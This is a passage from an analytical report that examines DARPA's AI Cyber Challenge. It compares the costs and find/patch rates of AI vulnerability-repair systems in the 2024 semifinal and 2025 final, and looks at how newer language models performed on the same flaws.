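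Duplicates are the most likely explanation. The study's counts exclude them, but a count of every PoV that reproduced a crash would include them. If all of Lacrosse's 1,200 or more PoVs for one planted flaw worked and DARPA counted them, they made up over half of the 2,360 successes, and one system stuck on a single flaw sharply lowered the average cost.

This remains a guess. DARPA did not publish the number of successes in its announcement, in Carney's slides or in the podcast. AIxCC's public archive contains the competition's infrastructure and challenges, but checking the figure would require records of what each system submitted and how the organisers judged it.

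### The cost of finding and repairing a flaw

The cost per flaw is more useful than the cost per submission to anyone deciding whether to use such a system. The last two rows of this table show the $359,000 divided by the 43 planted flaws patched and by the 54 found.

| Unit | Number | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Success, as DARPA counted it | about 2,360 (implied) | $152 |
| Correct submission, without duplicates | about 430 | $830 |
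| One system's attempt at one challenge | 371 | $970 |
| Planted flaw patched by at least one system | 43 | $8,300 |
| Planted flaw found by at least one system | 54 | $6,600 |

The costs per flaw can't be added up, because each one already includes the whole $359,000. They also overstate what one system would cost, because the seven systems did much of the same work. The 203 correct PoVs covered about 79 different flaws, planted and real, so two or three systems typically found the same one. Running only Theori's system would have cost about $1,600 per accurate patch and produced 20 of them. Running all seven cost 11 times as much and repaired more flaws, including some that Theori's system missed.

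If some of the patches that passed the contest's checks were wrong, the true cost per repaired flaw was higher.

DARPA supported its claim that the systems work "for a fraction of the cost of traditional methods" by comparing the $152 with bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay to outsiders who report flaws. DARPA said these range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. But a bounty pays for a whole finding, usually a previously unknown flaw that the company accepts as genuine, while the $152 covers one submission, which may concern a flaw that the organisers planted and other systems had already found.

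Real flaws allow a closer comparison with bug bounties. The teams found 18 by DARPA's first count and 25 by the study's, which works out at about $20,000 or $14,000 each. These figures overstate the cost of finding a real flaw, because most of the money went on challenges with planted flaws and the systems also produced patches, which bounty hunters seldom have to write. However, some of the real flaws were ordinary bugs for which nobody would pay a bounty, and excluding them would raise the cost per flaw. All the costs per flaw fall within the range that DARPA gave for bounties, so the final doesn't show that the systems were cheaper.

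Fisher instead compared the machines with the time a person would need, which could well favour the machines. At an assumed wage of $100 an hour, Theori's $1,600 would buy 16 hours of an engineer's work, which is not long to find an unknown flaw in unfamiliar code, prove it and repair it. But no human team worked on the same challenges, so there is no measured human time to compare with the cost.

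### What the costs leave out

The $359,000 covers only the computing and model queries of the scored round. Building the systems cost far more. The finalists together received $14 million after the semifinal, about 39 times the cost of the run. DARPA also gave each team $100,000 of Azure computing for development, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave every team $50,000 in model credits. The systems are now free to use, so a new user doesn't have to pay these development costs again, but would have to pay engineers to install and maintain a system designed for a large cloud budget.

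The organisers did some of the work that a user would face. They supplied a harness and a working build for every scored challenge, and paid to add several important projects to OSS-Fuzz to make this possible. After the round, they checked the submissions. The maintainers of a project without harnesses would have to write some first, and then review the patches themselves.

The contest had an unusually large number of flaws, with 63 in 48 challenges. Ordinary software probably has fewer that a fuzzer or a model can reach through a harness, especially if OSS-Fuzz has tested it for years. The cost of a scan depends mainly on how long the machines run and how often they query a model, so each flaw would cost more to find if there were fewer of them.

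## Comparison with the 2024 semifinal

At the semifinal, held at DEF CON in August 2024, DARPA tested nearly 40 systems on modified copies of five projects (DARPA, 2024). Three were written in C (the Linux kernel, the web server Nginx and the database engine SQLite3) and two in Java (Jenkins, which automates software builds, and Apache Tika, which reads many file formats). Trail of Bits (2024) counted 39 teams, so the 42 that Zhang and colleagues count probably include a few that entered without fielding a system.

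Together the systems found 22 planted flaws and patched 15, 11 in C and four in Java. The 2024 announcement did not include the total number of flaws the organisers had planted. Carney later gave it as 59, which means the systems found 37 per cent and patched 25 per cent. Team Atlanta's system also found one real flaw, in SQLite3.

Soon after the semifinal, Wheeler (2024) noted in *AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) semi-final results from DEF CON 32 (2024)* that the systems had found and fixed many flaws in Nginx and a few in most of the other projects, but had struggled with the kernel. According to *Two-year Recap* (lkmidas, 2025), only the team 42-b3yond-6ug found a flaw in the kernel. A team did not need to find many flaws to reach the final. The AIxCC dashboard describes the seven finalists only as having found more than one flaw, in more than one class.

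### The semifinal's rules

Each system worked on one project at a time, with four hours per project. Trail of Bits (2024) reported a limit of $100 per project for language-model queries. Every system ran on three machines with 64 processor cores each. Teams could use only the models on a list that Theori preserved with its semifinal code, not models they had trained themselves. The newest on the list were the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o and the June 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

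The other rules are in DARPA's *AIxCC Semifinal Competition (ASC) Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2024). The organisers gave each project a short history of recent changes and planted at most one flaw per change. To prove a flaw, a system had to submit an input that made the program fail, and name both the change that introduced the flaw and the sanitizer that would catch it. A sanitizer is a tool that stops a program when it detects a particular kind of error. Naming the wrong sanitizer earned no points, and proving the same flaw twice counted as a mistake. A system could submit a patch only for a flaw it had already proved. It was then told whether the patched program built, but not whether the patch worked.

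The score for the whole contest was:

team score = D × A × [α log10(1 + V/α) + βP]

Here V is the number of flaws proved, P is the number patched, and α and β are constants. Because of the logarithm, each further proof was worth less than the one before, while every patch was worth the same. The accuracy multiplier A fell as rejected submissions accumulated. The diversity multiplier D rewarded systems that handled many types of weakness:

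D = 1 + [log10(1 + d) + log10(1 + p)] / [2 log10(1 + n)]

A system's multiplier depended on how many of the contest's vulnerability types it found and patched. With seven types, a system that found three and patched one had a multiplier of 1.5, and the maximum was 2. Speed mattered only as the last of several tie-breakers.

### DARPA's account of the improvement

The table compares the semifinal with the final and shows the final's rates before and after DARPA corrected the number of planted flaws from 70 to 63.

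| Measure | Semifinal | Final, first announced | Final, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 70 | 63 |
| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (77%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (61%) | 43 (68%) |
| Patched, as a share of those found | 68% | 80% | 80% |
| Average time to patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 | 18 |

DARPA cited the rises from 37 to 86 per cent and from 25 to 68 per cent as evidence that the technology had "advanced significantly". It added that teams had done best in C at the semifinal but had similar success in C and Java in the final.

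The second claim is hard to check, because the semifinal's 11 C patches and four Java patches can't be turned into rates without the number of flaws planted in each language. Java accounted for 37 per cent of the planted flaws in the final and, by Zhang and colleagues' breakdown of the scores, 34 per cent of all patch points. Those points include patches for real flaws, and by DARPA's first count all of those patches were in Java, so the systems probably did somewhat worse on the planted Java flaws than on the planted C flaws. The real flaws are better evidence of progress in Java, because the systems found no real Java flaws in the semifinal and 12 in the final.

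Fisher, of DARPA, said on the agency's podcast that many competitors had at first been sceptical of AI and expected traditional program analysis to win, but had come to see how much AI could add. Carney, also of DARPA, called the results "the new floor". Team Atlanta's experience fits Fisher's account. After the semifinal, the team wrote that having to supply a crashing input had discouraged the use of language models for finding bugs and pushed it towards fuzzing. The final kept that requirement, but by then five of the seven systems had language-model agents that wrote such inputs.

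### Finding and repairing

A system normally has to find a flaw before it can patch it, so the share of planted flaws patched is the share found multiplied by the share of those found that were patched.

| Rate | Semifinal | Final | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found, of those planted | 22/59 = 37.3% | 54/63 = 85.7% | 2.30 |
| Patched, of those found | 15/22 = 68.2% | 43/54 = 79.6% | 1.17 |
| Patched, of those planted | 15/59 = 25.4% | 43/63 = 68.3% | 2.68 |

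Most of the rise in the patch rate came from finding more flaws. If the finalists had still found 54 flaws but repaired them at the semifinal's rate, they would have patched about 37, or 58 per cent of those planted. If they had found flaws at the semifinal's rate and repaired them at the final's rate, they would have patched about 30 per cent.

At the semifinal, the systems had already repaired 68 per cent of the flaws they found, by coincidence the same figure that DARPA gives for the final. The announcement obscures this by presenting both patch rates as shares of the flaws identified. Read literally, it implies that the systems became nearly three times as good at repairing what they found.

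The small improvement in repair could be chance, since three more patches at the semifinal would have put its rate above the final's. But the 22 flaws found in 2024 were probably among the easier ones. The flaws found in the final probably included harder ones, and patches there had to pass stricter checks, so the factor of 1.17 may understate how much repair improved.

### How far the comparison holds

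Almost every condition changed between the two events. The last column of the table gives the likely effect of each change on the final's rates.

| Condition | Semifinal | Final | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 4 hours per project | 6 or 12 hours per challenge | Higher |
| Model spending per team | Up to $500 in total | Up to $50,000 | Higher |
| Language models | Mid-2024, no custom models | Up to mid-2025, custom models allowed | Higher |
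| Practice | Trial runs on sample projects | Three full practice rounds | Higher |
| Build and test set-up | Different for each project | Standard OSS-Fuzz format | Higher |
| Linux kernel | Included | Dropped | Higher |
| Proof of a flaw | Crash, faulty change and sanitizer | Crash | Higher |
| Patches for unproved flaws | Not accepted | Accepted | Slightly higher |
| Identity of the projects | Three of five known beforehand | Secret | Lower |
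| Where the flaws were | In recent changes | Anywhere in the code for 33 of 63 | Lower |
| Test of a patch | Organisers' tests and inputs | Also all teams' PoVs | Lower |
| Number of systems | Nearly 40 | 7 | Lower |

Teams had far more resources in the final than in the semifinal. The finalists spent an average of about $11,700 each on models, 23 times the semifinal's limit, and even Lacrosse spent slightly more than that limit. Their systems could also query the models faster. In the semifinal, a system could exchange 80,000 tokens (short pieces of text) a minute with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For the final, according to *ATLANTIS*, Team Atlanta's technical report (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), the organisers negotiated a limit of nearly 1.8 million tokens a minute for its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.

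Computing power increased by a similar factor. In the semifinal, three 64-core machines running for four hours provided 768 core-hours per project. In the final, Team Atlanta planned for about 18,000 core-hours per challenge. A semifinal project had about 12 planted flaws, compared with 1.3 in an average scored challenge in the final, so the semifinal systems had far less computing power per flaw.

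The rates probably also rose because teams had made their systems more reliable and the organisers had made the projects easier to run. The team 42-b3yond-6ug scored nothing on some semifinal projects because its system hit build errors that the team had never tested for, and lkmidas describes this as the main lesson the team took into the final. Each semifinal project had also needed a lot of engineering of its own, so for the final the organisers used projects in the OSS-Fuzz format, with harnesses and build instructions that followed a common pattern.

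Dropping the kernel must also have helped. It has about 20 million lines of code, and Team Atlanta thought that no system had worked properly on it. The semifinal systems found one flaw in the kernel and 21 in the other four projects. If the kernel had 15 of the 59 planted flaws, the systems found 48 per cent of those in the other projects. Dropping the kernel would explain the whole rise to 86 per cent only if it had contained about 35 of the planted flaws. Nginx had 14, which would leave only ten for Jenkins, SQLite3 and Tika together. Dropping the kernel could therefore account for a substantial part of the gain, but hardly all of it.

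The flaws may also have been easier to find in the final. The conventional fuzzer that Zhang and colleagues tested found 54 per cent of them, a larger share than all the semifinal systems together found in their round, although the fuzzer worked under easier conditions. A higher rate in the final therefore does not alone show that AI had improved.

The new rule, which let teams patch flaws they had not proved, probably made little difference to the totals. Zhang and colleagues report that the organisers dropped the requirement for proof because it disadvantaged systems that were good at patching but weak at discovery. However, only three finalists built their systems to patch unproved flaws, and DARPA describes the 43 patched flaws as a subset of the 54 found.

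Other changes made the final harder, and they deserve as much weight. Seven systems found a much larger share of the flaws than nearly 40 had in the semifinal, even though more systems normally find more between them, because each may find something the others miss. Six of the seven finalists each proved at least 28 flaws, including real ones, more than the whole semifinal field found together. The finalists also didn't know which projects to expect, whereas semifinal teams had been able to prepare for Nginx, Jenkins and the kernel, though not for SQLite3 and Tika.

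The average patching time fell from two hours to 45 minutes, but this is weaker evidence of progress. A late patch could lose up to half its points in the final, while semifinal teams had almost no reason to hurry. A semifinal system also had about a dozen flaws to work through on three machines, so some patches would have come late even if each took only minutes to write. DARPA (2025) quoted Carney as saying that the semifinal had shown AI systems could patch flaws "in minutes", and he may have meant the time taken to write each patch.

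### The effect of newer language models

Testing different models on the same flaws is one way to separate the effect of better models from the other changes. *HonestCyberEval* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2024) did this with the 14 flaws planted in the semifinal's copy of Nginx, and later added models from 2025. Each model received the harness, the faulty source files and the name of the sanitizer, and had to produce an input that would trigger the flaw. After a failure, the model received the program's output, critiqued its own attempt and tried again, up to 15 times per flaw.

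| Model | Version | Flaws triggered, of 14 | Cost of the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 | $40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 6 | $11 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 13 | $106 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 10 | $41 |
| GPT-4.5-preview | February 2025 | 7 | $327 |

Semifinal teams had access to these versions of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the three models that two of the finalists used most, triggered 1.7 times as many flaws as Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the same tasks. OpenAI's o1-preview, which works through a problem at length before answering, came out only a month after the semifinal. It triggered all but one of the flaws and cost about as much as a semifinal team could spend on a single project. Newer models were not always better, as the result for GPT-4.5-preview shows.

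The organisers published the Nginx flaws and their solutions after the semifinal, so the 2025 models could have been trained on them, though Ristea and Mavroudis thought this unlikely. This is even less likely to explain o1-preview's results, because that model appeared so soon afterwards. The test was also easier than the contest, because the models did not have to search for the faulty files. It measured only the step from suspicious code to a working proof, but a better model greatly improved the results at that step without a larger budget or easier flaws.
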